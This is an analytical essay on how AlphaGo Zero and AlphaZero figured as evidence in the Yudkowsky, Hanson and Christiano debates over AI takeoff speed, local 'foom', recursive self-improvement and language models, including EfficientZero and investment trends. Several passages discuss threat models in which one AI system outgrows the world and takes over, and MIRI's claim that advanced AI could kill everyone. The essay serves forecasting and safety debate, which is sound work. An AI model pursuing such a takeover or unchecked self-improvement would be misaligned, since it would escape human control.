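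This argument depends on the premise that generality makes progress easier. That is somewhat plausible, since a system that can carry what it learns from one task to the next should need less help with each new task. But simple designs may do best on narrow tasks. A Go program has to master only one set of rules and one goal, while a general system has to cope with language, physical objects, people and goals that nobody has written down, and may need many more parts. If so, we would expect to see something like AlphaGo Zero first whether general AI turns out to be simple or complicated. Hanson replied similarly, saying that one capable system with mainly one simple tool is little evidence about broad systems.

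Evidence shifts the odds between two views by how much more likely it was under one than under the other. If someone with Yudkowsky's view would have given a result like AlphaGo Zero a 20 percent chance beforehand, and someone with Hanson's view 10 percent, then anyone who started with even odds should favour Yudkowsky two to one. If the person with Hanson's view would have said 18 percent, the odds move only to about 1.1 to one. Neither man had made such a forecast in 2008, so each could decide afterwards how much the result should have surprised the other.

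### The lost bet

Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed" of its gains. In his view, reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position, in the direction away from Hanson's, so both men were wrong but Hanson was further off.

Speed, location and self-improvement were separate questions in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and Hanson mainly objected to a local takeoff, not a fast one. The speed of AlphaGo's progress surprised Yudkowsky. If the two had disagreed only about speed, that would suggest Yudkowsky was closer, just as a guess of 5 kilos is closer than a guess of 2 when a parcel weighs 9. But a surprise about speed in one game doesn't show who was closer on where the gains would end up.

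Yudkowsky also noted that his argument did not need progress this fast. His 2008 case would have held even if Go programs had taken another twenty years to beat professionals, because he expected the explosion to come later, once AI could do AI research. Since slow progress in Go would not have counted much against his view, AlphaGo Zero's fast progress cannot count very strongly in its favour.

### From the foom debate to the human ceiling

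Other writers used the example without mentioning Hanson. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* contrasts AlphaZero with forty years of steady work on chess programs, which relied on vast specialist human knowledge to go from amateur play in 1957 to superhuman play in 1997. The article calls AI's ability to learn games perhaps the most important sign of things to come. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 about whether gains like those in Go were typical.

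By 2022, Yudkowsky was using the example for a different purpose, to answer people who think that AI will reach human ability and then struggle to go further because it has nobody left to learn from. His list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, begins with the claim that "AlphaZero blew past all accumulated human knowledge about Go" after about a day of self-play. He concluded that neither human ability nor human learning speed is an upper limit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and that events will not by default happen slowly enough for people to react.

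This is a more modest claim than the one in 2017, and AlphaZero supports it better. The program passed the human level without slowing down there. "About a day" is also fair, since the 2018 paper gives 30 hours for it to overtake AlphaGo Lee. But Yudkowsky adds in the same item that something much smarter than a human could learn from less evidence than humans need. In principle, very little evidence could be enough. One yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so twenty well-chosen observations could pick out one hypothesis among a million equally likely ones. AlphaZero isn't an example of this, because it learned from millions of games.

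The claim about a single laboratory has also changed. MIRI's list estimates that five other developers will be able to destroy the world with AI two years after the leader can. A takeoff could still be local, because a two-year lead is plenty if the takeoff lasts weeks. But the danger then depends on how fast AI improves once it is powerful, and much less on rivals being unable to copy the leader.

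### Was self-improvement ever the point?

Critics asked why Yudkowsky had spent so many years on self-improvement if AI could make huge gains without it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put the question to him in a published conversation in 2021. Yudkowsky's MIRI colleagues Soares and Bensinger offered an answer in June 2022 in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*

They wrote that around 2008 most people either ignored advanced AI or thought that it could not get far beyond humans. Recursive self-improvement was an argument that it could. Even someone who doubted that people would ever design a vastly superhuman AI might accept that a sufficiently smart AI could design a better one. They called this argument "super conservative" for that reason, and said AlphaZero vindicated it, because a system far from general intelligence left human culture behind without any self-improvement.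 They now thought that people might "fumble their way" to AI with drastic abilities before the AI did much to improve itself.

The defence works for the claim that AI can greatly exceed humans. But AlphaZero added little to that claim in games, because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov two decades earlier. AlphaZero was new because it learned without human games. Soares and Bensinger blur this by dating AI's passing of human culture to 2016, when the winning version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which had not, came in 2017.

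A reviewer on the same page also disputed the history. MIRI was previously the Singularity Institute, which planned to build a "seed AI", a small program that would understand and improve its own code. The reviewer cited the institute's website from around 2006 and a 2011 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky jokingly described his employer as an institute for carefully programmed intelligence explosions. So self-improvement was part of what its researchers expected and hoped to bring about, as well as an argument they used with sceptics.

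Soares and Bensinger concede part of this. They say seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off, and that MIRI's staff were slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI at 10 to 40 percent. His impression is that he and Yudkowsky changed their minds more after AlphaGo than a number of other people in their community did. So AlphaGo mattered to them partly because it corrected their own view of how people would build advanced AI.

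### Two opposite lessons for language models

Large language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, which raises the question of whether they can surpass those people. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, using AlphaGo as the main example. AlphaGo trained extensively on human games and still beat the best players, and AlphaGo Zero then went further without human games. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system's design and the amount of computation it can use are more important limits than human data.

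In 2017, Yudkowsky had stressed how much better the program became without human games. Here the point is that human games do not hold a program back. AlphaGo fits the question imperfectly, because it also improved by playing itself, and the network that DeepMind trained only on human games soon lost to the self-play version. AlphaGo does show that a system can start by imitating people and then surpass them, if it has some other way to improve.

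The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a separate argument about AI trained only to predict. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering the laws that govern its motion. An AI trained to predict his next entry would do best if it worked out how planets move, so it could come to know more than Brahe did. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's laws.

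Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, took nearly the opposite lesson from AlphaZero in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that imitating human text gives language models their abilities quickly but leaves them with a natural ceiling near existing human knowledge. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, which would start from scratch and work its way up to human understanding, and he prefers AlphaZero as the analogy for it. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more, because nothing about its learning method changes at the human level.

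Byrnes estimates that this future AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, which might take two years or happen within a single training run. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to contrast this with the view of researchers who expect language models themselves to bring about a sharp takeoff:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

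Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In Byrnes's account, those researchers think recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, but that the effort will rise more steeply. Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff without any particular increase in effort, because he thinks recalcitrance will be low once people find the right method. He also disagrees with Yudkowsky's emphasis on AI research by AI, because he thinks an AI good enough to do that research will already be good at nearly everything else.

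A long comment under the post used AlphaGo Zero's training curve to argue against Yudkowsky. Between hours 15 and 40 of a run, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best one, and by hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computation as by hour 15. Allowing for slower progress in practice, the commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computation. The commenter also pointed out that computer Go and chess took many years to pass through the human range, and expected developers to combine any new method with imitation because that would give them useful results sooner.

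Byrnes and the commenter are partly counting different things. AlphaGo Zero went from amateur to superhuman in one run, without new ideas from its designers, so the analogy supports Byrnes's point about research effort. It does not show that training a human-level AI will take little computation. Byrnes thinks it will, and guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough, but he bases this on his views about the brain. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for self-play, so it does not support his guess.

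### AlphaZero and the return of self-improvement

Forethought, a research organisation, recently used the example in an argument like the one Yudkowsky made in 2008, although the takeoff it describes does begin with AI improving AI, inside a data centre. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds to the objection that an AI which learns from computer tasks may do badly at work in the physical world. It argues that a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the learning method that mastered chess also mastered Go. So an AI could invent a much more efficient learning method in the data centre, and that method would probably carry over to real jobs.

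AlphaZero illustrates the distinction well, but it is weaker evidence about the step the argument needs, because chess, shogi and Go have rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Forethought gives a better example, the Transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed it for text, but it also worked for sound, images and controlling agents.

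## Hanson's case: one more simple tool

Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was little evidence either way. He first replied to Yudkowsky on Facebook. When Yudkowsky reposted his essay on the forum LessWrong without those replies, Hanson wrote his own post, "What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?", which GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of the forum, lists under 22 October.

Hanson agreed that an economy run on AI could grow faster than ours. But foom, as he framed it, requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world combined, over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy, and Go is one task. He wrote that AI had often made quick progress in narrow fields, but that progress averaged over all fields had been slow. He estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries.

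That estimate came from asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had come. Hanson told AI Impacts that he trusted such answers more than researchers' guesses about AI as a whole, which change with the wording of the question. In one survey, for example, researchers' estimate of the time until most jobs were lost was roughly twice their estimate of the time until computers could do almost everything.

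### Sorting, regression and Go

Computer science has long had what Hanson called simple general tools. A sorting program puts a long list in order far faster than a person can, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, can predict better than people do. Both have simple designs and work in many fields. Yet these tools together have come nowhere near human-level general AI. Most real software combines tools in complicated ways, and programmers' main difficulty is managing that complexity. Hanson argued that in such systems the overall design matters much less than the many details.

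Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as a new simple tool, or as something built from one. He expected people to find more such tools and doubted that this was the last one they would need.

Hanson rejected the view that, once people have enough simple tools, a few fairly obvious combinations may do nearly every job in the economy. On that view, the team that finds the last missing tool might then foom. He conceded that neither this view nor his own was easy to disprove. People will find a new tool from time to time on either view, so finding one doesn't help much in choosing between them.

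Hanson thought systems that are both strong and broad would be better evidence. The human brain is one, and he took it to be complex. He suggested that, until people build artificial ones, we look at how complex the strongest and broadest existing systems are, even if they fall far short of human ability.

This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's inference from Go to general AI. But Hanson's post does not address the other half of his 2008 position, that builders would have to inherit much of what humans already know. AlphaGo Zero challenged that half most.

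### Adding a tool or removing complexity

Several readers thought Hanson had misdescribed the result. Earlier game programs captured a game's structure through a complicated combination of parts. AlphaGo Zero needed very little information specific to Go, and its designers made it stronger by removing parts. One reader described this as "complex details being removed to improve performance".

Hanson replied that he was treating it as the step from knowing N simple general tools to knowing N+1. The reader answered that tools differ in how much they can do, and that this one gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier ones. Hanson disagreed with that claim.

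The readers were right about Go, but any successful tool removes complexity from the job it does, as regression does when it replaces many separate judgements with one procedure. This would count against Hanson only if it continued at higher levels. A commenter who leaned towards his side described what that would look like. Researchers would try many variations on a design, find an idea that let the system learn the part they had been adjusting, and then repeat the process with the new design. Without such a trend, the commenter expected AI to improve as ordinary software does, by adding subsystems and covering more special cases.

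Hanson gave a statistical reason not to infer much from one discovery. A large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and over a longer period the two can cancel out. Suppose one person thinks a big new tool appears every five years on average and another thinks every ten. A discovery doubles the odds in favour of the first person, while each year without one cuts them by about 10 percent. After seven years with a single discovery, the odds are about where they started.

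The calculation depends on how many discoveries there were. Another reader counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth example, because neural networks had already done well at recognising images and playing Atari video games. Four discoveries in seven years would move the odds to about eight to one. The discoveries could also be one tool that kept working on new problems, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But all the examples at the time were fairly narrow.

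Readers also argued about whether general intelligence is made of many specialised parts. One wrote that humans never evolved separate abilities for physics, chemistry and computer science, so an AI that could do one of these like a human would probably gain the others at about the same time. Another compared the mind to a toolbox, where each tool does one small job and most pieces of furniture need several tools, rather than one tool for wardrobes and another for chests of drawers. This reply makes Hanson's position easier to defend, because an AI could improve at many subjects together and still depend on many specialised parts.

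Someone asked what evidence would persuade people on Hanson's side that general AI would foom. A reader who found him more convincing than Yudkowsky named two things:

- a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and much the same throughout;
- long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

The second is close to Hanson's own criterion. Another reader, undecided about takeoff speed, would have thought a fast takeoff more likely if research had shown that computers need much less information than humans to find patterns, or that the speed of human thought accounts for most of the time important research takes. A third would have counted it as evidence against foom if researchers had worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and seen no large improvement.

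### Lumpiness

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson put much of the disagreement in terms of lumpiness, meaning how much of progress comes from a few big discoveries rather than thousands of small ones.

Lumpiness matters for takeoff because a team can leap ahead only if there is something big for it to find. It also affects how much warning people would get. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, then the chance is about half a percent each year and about 9.5 percent over the next 20 years. If it takes three equal discoveries, one after the other, with the same average total, the chance of finishing within 20 years is about 0.4 percent. In general, the spread around an average time $T$ with $k$ equal steps is

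$$\sigma = \frac{T}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With a hundred steps, the spread is 20 years, and the chance of finishing in the first 20 years is practically zero. Hanson gave both ends of this range in the interview. One is a half-percent chance each year, and the other is a long wait that turns out about 10 percent longer or shorter than expected.

Hanson's evidence that progress is fairly smooth came from outside AI. A few papers get many citations, but they account for a fairly small part of the total, and this is true in every academic field. Records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 show some jumps in speed and efficiency, but even the biggest are a small part of the total improvement. He thought tools followed the same pattern, with most of their value spread over many specific ones. A commenter on his blog gave an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers.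 The program that beat the best human players in 2015 had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many were small.

Hanson admitted that AlphaGo was a lump. It did not fit the view that every team always makes equal progress, but he thought it was in line with how lumpy progress in computing had been over the previous 70 years.

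These comparisons are a sensible starting point, but they have weaknesses. Citations measure how much attention researchers pay to an idea, which only loosely indicates how much the idea improves a machine. And even if most innovations are small, intelligence could be an exception. Hanson acknowledged that someone could believe researchers had found only small lumps so far because they had not yet reached "the mother lode". To believe that, he said, one has to think that intelligence is fundamentally simple, and he suspected that people got this idea from admiring brilliant academics such as the mathematician John von Neumann. That may explain why some people hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

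Smooth progress can also be fast. The calculation above assumes an average of 200 years. If the average is 20, a hundred small steps will bring human-level AI in about 20 years, with more warning than a single breakthrough would give.

### What would change his mind

AI Impacts asked Hanson what evidence would shift his view. Besides a large difference in design between human and other primate brains, he most wanted to see big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. In his years as an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers always presented a system's architecture as the reason for its success, but he thought most good systems were good because people had put a lot of work into them.

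He proposed that researchers test this directly by building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measuring how much architecture and effort each contributed. If a better architecture improved performance by 10 percent, it would be worth having but would change little about takeoff. If it made a system 10 or 100 times better, one team could suddenly be far ahead of everyone else.

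DeepMind had already run part of this experiment in Go when it compared four networks. The residual design and the merging of policy and value each added about 600 Elo points. A 600-point advantage means odds of about 32 to 1 in a single game, and 1,200 points means about 1,000 to 1. But odds of winning at Go don't measure general ability, and the residual design came from published work on image recognition that other laboratories could also use. The comparison is evidence that architecture can have large effects in one field, and it does little to show that a team could keep such gains to itself.

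Hanson also wanted to track how far employers had automated each kind of job. He had studied ratings of about 800 American occupations over 20 years. Around 25 ordinary features of a job predicted half of the variation in how automated it was, and this relationship hardly changed over the period. Increases in automation had almost no effect on employment or wages. The ratings would suit his question better than a game does because they cover the economy. But most automation has nothing to do with AI, and job statistics would reflect an AI only after firms had begun to use it.

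### Language models and the test of complexity

Large language models are the kind of evidence Hanson asked for in 2017. They write, translate, program and answer questions about most subjects, and most use the same basic design, a Transformer made of one kind of block repeated many times. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it would also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. He wrote that a very simple off-the-shelf design with a lot of computation had beaten many kinds of specialised algorithms, even without extra training for each task.

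In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson granted much of this. He wrote that recent systems used relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms, and performed well on "an impressively wide range of tasks". He also said they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture", though perhaps no greater than in most earlier AI systems. He still thought they could offer only weak evidence about advanced general AI, because he believed such AI was a long way off.

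Someone defending Hanson could reply that the complexity is still there, in the enormous number of parameters that training sets. His readers argued over this in 2017. One said that a network before training and the same network after millions of games are different objects, and that only the first should count when judging how complicated a design is. The human genome, which holds the instructions for growing a brain, takes up only about 770 megabytes. Another reader answered that training data must count for something, or one could call any program simple by treating its code as data for something else to read. Self-play data would then add the least complexity, because the program makes it from the rules.

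The right way to count complexity depends on what the complexity is supposed to prevent. Hanson argued that it would keep any single team from getting far ahead, because no team could supply so much detail alone. That is a serious obstacle if programmers have to write the details, but a much smaller one if a training run can extract them from text. Language models are complicated after training, but a single company can train one with a fairly simple procedure, so they are evidence against Hanson's view that AI needs complicated designs. They support his view that it needs human knowledge, because they get that knowledge from text that people wrote.

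AI designs have become somewhat more complicated since 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four sources of progress: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning (training by reward), extra computation while the model answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. That is more than one simple tool, but far fewer than the thousands of separate pieces that Hanson's picture suggests. The software around an agent may contain a great many details, however.

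Hanson's view of intelligence as a large set of limited abilities still has supporters. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2026 that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever fine distinctions one draws. Alexander's point is hard to dispute as a description, and it makes it hard to argue that AI can improve in only one field at a time. But it doesn't show whether one developer will leave the others behind.

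In *Foom Update*, Hanson observed that the best language models were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system becoming vastly better than the rest. There is good reason to expect small gaps when designs are simple, since simple designs are easier for rivals to copy. Language models therefore weaken Hanson's 2017 argument that broad ability needs complicated systems, but they also give him another reason to doubt a local takeoff.

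### Hanson on foom after ChatGPT

Hanson restated his position in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He still expected economic growth to speed up enormously sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, with the transition taking about a decade. He rejected the idea that one small AI project would produce the change by itself, because innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. He accepted that a single innovation probably lay behind each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions, but said large parts of the world had grown together each time.

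According to Hanson, foom needs several things to happen together. One project has to find an extremely powerful innovation and stop others from using it while its system grows. The system must become far smarter than its rivals in nearly every important area and solve the huge problem of coordinating its own activities. It must also be an agent with its own plans and goals, whereas most software is a tool. He found this logically possible but very far from past experience, and he thought chatbots were especially unlike such a system.

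A few days later he replied to people who expected next-word predictors to reach human ability with enough data and hardware. He wrote that human ability would not be enough for foom. The system would also need to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures, and even then nothing would guarantee an explosion.

In another 2023 essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argued more briefly that foom is improbable, because very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are "each quite rare". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would produce fast progress and broad abilities at once. If each of the three had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of foom would be one in a thousand if they were independent, but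 one in a hundred if the first always brought the second with it. Hanson also asked in the essay why people are so ready to treat AIs as an alien "other", a theme he took up again in a September 2026 post called "Don't Other AIs".

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a supporter of Yudkowsky's view, is the most direct challenge to Hanson's method. It argues that some possible AI designs could easily plan ways to bring about almost any outcome, and that these designs will be fairly simple because engineering things in the physical world is not a hard problem in the mathematical sense. If so, we can learn things about an unprecedented future from computer science that we can't learn from historical trends. That is a fair reason not to rely on economic history alone. But even if a simple design exists, people may not find it soon, and more than one team may find it.

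A stronger reply uses Hanson's own criterion, because it does not depend on accepting a theory of what AI could be. He asked to see broad systems, and the broad systems that arrived had simple designs. His estimate of centuries also looks weaker than it did in 2017. Todd scored forecasts against progress in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting political events) underestimated it most. Todd did not score Hanson, and 18 months of fast progress cannot refute a forecast about centuries. But Hanson based his forecast on the rate of past progress, and that rate has risen.

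His 2022 claim that AI systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" has held up even worse. A commenter under *Foom Update* was already arguing for what he called human-assisted foom, in which AI tools make it easier for people to design and test the next AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects, like Hanson, that AI will change the economy without one sudden break. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He defended treating AI as a normal technology unless something like recursive self-improvement brings a discontinuity, and argued that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

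## Christiano's case: jumps happen where little is invested

Yudkowsky had compared Paul Christiano's idea of capability amplification with AlphaGo Zero. Christiano expects AI to speed up economic growth enormously within a few years, but along trends that people can follow on a graph. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander describes him as the heir to Hanson's gradualist side of the argument, but adds that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

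### A slow takeoff that is very fast

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now doubles roughly every two decades and has never grown as fast as his slow takeoff would require.

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build a worse version of AGI first. That version would have almost as large an effect as the better one. By the time anyone has an AI that could outmatch today's world, the world will already have changed, and rivals will have powerful systems of their own. He thought this pattern fitted the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

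Christiano thought the best argument against his view was Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If a slightly worse AGI is like a chimp, it will be of little use to anyone, and the full AGI will come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every version useful, so the AI equivalent of a chimp should be much more capable than a real chimp.

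Hanson also expected gains to spread widely, partly because he thought minds were complicated collections of parts. When a reader asked about Hanson, Christiano said that such claims were irrelevant to his own conclusion and that he disagreed with many of them. AlphaGo Zero's simple design therefore counts against part of Hanson's case but not against Christiano's.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed their differences in online chats between September and November 2021. They disagreed most about the years before the takeoff. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect until late, because a system that does 99 percent of a job is often nearly worthless. His example was a driverless car that can handle 99 percent of road situations. He also thought regulation would keep AI out of work such as building houses.

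Christiano proposed asking, for any AI, how long it would need to foom by itself. He expected that time to fall smoothly, perhaps halving every year. An AI that needs two years would then appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would have finished long before the faster one appeared. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted the gap would be longer than two years.

Smooth progress could still end abruptly. In one scenario Christiano described, AI's output doubles once a year while people do the research. Once AI does the research instead, the next doublings take six months and then three. If the times kept halving, all the doublings after that switch would fit into a single year. He thought this version, in which AI has little economic effect beforehand, was coherent but unlikely.

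### Why the money matters

Christiano summed up his expectations in two rules. When many people work on a problem and make steady progress, giant jumps are rare and account for a minority of the total gain. When a problem is worth a lot of money, many people usually work on it. He said that the chance of a jump falls as effort rises but never reaches zero.

On this account, researchers in a crowded field have already found most of the easy improvements, and the many small ones that remain average out to a fairly predictable rate of progress. In a neglected field, one well-funded newcomer can make years' worth of easy improvements at once. Christiano thought DeepMind had done this in Go, where there had been "extremely little investment" in better programs.

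AlphaZero's results roughly fit Christiano's argument that jumps are smaller where people have already done the work. Programmers had worked on chess engines for decades, and AlphaZero led Stockfish by only about 50 Elo points in their 2018 rematch. In Go, the forty-day AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 points above the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier. But frequent draws hold down rating gaps in chess, and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, DeepMind was aiming for a general method more than for the strongest possible chess engine.

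Commenters on the dialogues objected that the answer depends on how one defines a field. Breeders spent thousands of years and a great deal of money on faster horses before cars overtook them. Transport as a whole had attracted heavy investment, though cars at first had not. Christiano answered that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a large field people invest in it well before it catches up, so anyone tracking the performance of both would see the crossing in advance. Yudkowsky raised a harder example, the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small teams often beat large companies. Christiano had no real answer and said he would rather make predictions.

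For a valuable task, Christiano's view predicts that the leaders will be large, well-funded groups that keep improving at roughly their past rate. He and Yudkowsky discussed machine translation. Christiano's median guess for 2024 was that Google would have a fairly large lead and that real-time translation would be about as good as a strong bilingual speaker typing at full speed. Yudkowsky suspected that the few hundred people working on translation were mostly making small changes, which left room for a newcomer with a better idea. Christiano allowed that ten competent people might beat Google Translate on quality, but he would have been surprised to see outsiders do so at Google's low cost in the major languages.

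### Was AlphaGo a surprise?

Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about five years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, then revised this to about ten years when he redid the calculation in Elo. (He called the program AlphaZero but cited the AlphaGo Zero paper.) He granted that this was impressive but thought it was poor evidence about AI that mattered economically.

Christiano had begun by measuring progress in handicap stones, and Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made the jump look smaller. Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of the trend dated from 2014.

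Yudkowsky's larger complaint was about hindsight. He said that AI researchers had not announced, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to overtake the professionals. Skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them. Christiano said that AlphaGo was easy to see coming after an earlier paper on neural networks for Go, and that people had discussed this at the time. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had predicted it on record. Christiano offered to search his old comments, but the conversation moved on without an answer.

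Yudkowsky also said that the original AlphaGo had shocked him more than AlphaGo Zero, which was "precedented by then". This somewhat weakens his 2017 essay, which presented AlphaGo Zero as the new evidence. He thought AlphaGo Zero might still be the greater achievement, because it marked the end of game programming in general.

Neither man could point to a forecast that the other had got wrong. Christiano wanted to bet on almost anything, from benchmark scores to the size of industries. Yudkowsky replied that he would make the same guess as a good forecaster for most measurable trends over the next few years. He expected some of those trends to break but did not know which.

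### AlphaGo Zero as a pattern for safe training

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Christiano wrote about how its training loop, in which the search and the network improve each other, might help with AI safety. He proposed using the same kind of loop for a system that answers questions. The system would break a hard question into parts, have copies of itself answer them, and combine the results. Training would then teach it to give the combined answer directly.

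Christiano hoped this would avoid a common problem in reinforcement learning, the need to write down a reward that captures what people want. If each round of extra thinking kept the system's good intentions while improving its judgement, many rounds might produce a system that was both powerful and safe.

The comparison with Go is only partial. AlphaGo Zero imitates its own search, but it also learns from who won each game, which the rules determine exactly. A system that learns mostly from its own longer deliberation has no such outside check, so it could carry its mistakes from one round of training to the next.

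### The EfficientZero exhibit

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as a new example. The program was descended from AlphaZero through MuZero, a DeepMind system that had to learn for itself how its game worked. EfficientZero learned each of a set of Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky wrote that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" for the kind of AI he thought was closest to AGI.

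EfficientZero used 100,000 frames of play and MuZero used 200 million, but MuZero reached higher scores, so the ratio of 2,000 was only an upper limit on the improvement. The EfficientZero paper claimed average scores 170 to 180 percent better than the previous best after the same small amount of play. Yudkowsky thought that figure wasn't very informative either, and wanted to know how much more play the older method would need to reach the same score. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated about four times as much, by extending a line on a graph.

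Christiano accepted frames of play as the right unit. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the previous year's method, which had been perhaps a fourfold improvement on its predecessor. Another fourfold improvement after those did not look like a break in the trend. He thought the latest step was probably somewhat more than fourfold, though he counted progress clearly faster than the trend in only about eight of the 27 games.

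He also questioned using MuZero as the starting point, since DeepMind had not designed it to learn from so little play and a small academic group held the record at that task with a program called SPR. SPR was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next in a game but did no tree search. Combining SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's search was an obvious next step, and he guessed that a researcher in the field would have expected a large gain from it.

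Christiano said that if DeepMind had worked seriously on learning from little play and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of a big advance. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher in the conversation, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said the company had tried the main idea before it was interested in learning from little data, found no benefit, and left it alone for a while. DeepMind published a similar method the same week.

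Two days later Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked why a fourfold gain should trouble Christiano. Yudkowsky said he had first thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and agreed that fourfold over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. He later conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence for Christiano's view.

One of EfficientZero's creators told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured the comparison he wanted, so the fourfold figure remained an outsider's estimate. Christiano's earlier steps of four and two were also guesses, made after he saw the result.

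Yudkowsky argued in his defence that even a world full of sudden jumps looks smooth most of the time. If Christiano expects one field in ten to jump in a given year and Yudkowsky expects two in ten, each smooth case favours Christiano by 9 to 8 and each jump favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. About six smooth cases would cancel one jump, so one Atari result could not have settled the question.

### Cheetahs and investors

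Christiano's argument depends on money reaching the right kind of AI before that AI becomes powerful, and he agreed that this assumption was essential. He expected whatever leads to world-changing AI to have far more people working on it than language models had in 2021.

Yudkowsky doubted it because of how humans evolved. Long before agriculture, an investor who wanted the fastest animal would sensibly have improved cheetahs, because human intelligence does nothing for speed until people can build cars, and by then they already dominate the planet. In the same way, companies might invest heavily in specialised robots while a neglected line of research reached general AI.

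Christiano thought this compared the wrong skills. He cared about when AI could do the work of the people who design the robots and AI itself. He thought even a mediocre general AI would be extremely valuable for that work, so investors would put money into it years before a takeoff. He also estimated that a year of software progress helped only about as much as doubling the hardware, so a small team with a clever idea would still need many chips.

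On this question, events since then have favoured Christiano. Investors backed general-purpose language models heavily while the models were still unreliable. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, people should begin to suspect that Christiano was right. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. That total covers four companies and much besides AGI projects, but it is far closer to the future Christiano described.

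### What would count against smooth progress

Christiano named several things that would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world:

- a clever idea from an uncrowded field that produces a major AI application, such as the Atari result turning out to be crucial for robotics;
- frequent changes in design that improve economically useful abilities as much as making the model ten times larger would;
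- AI that looks very capable but adds little value, or an AI industry that stays small.

He allowed for a few such design changes, perhaps one for each important task, so his view is hard to refute with a single example. He accepted that and offered to bet on numbers instead.

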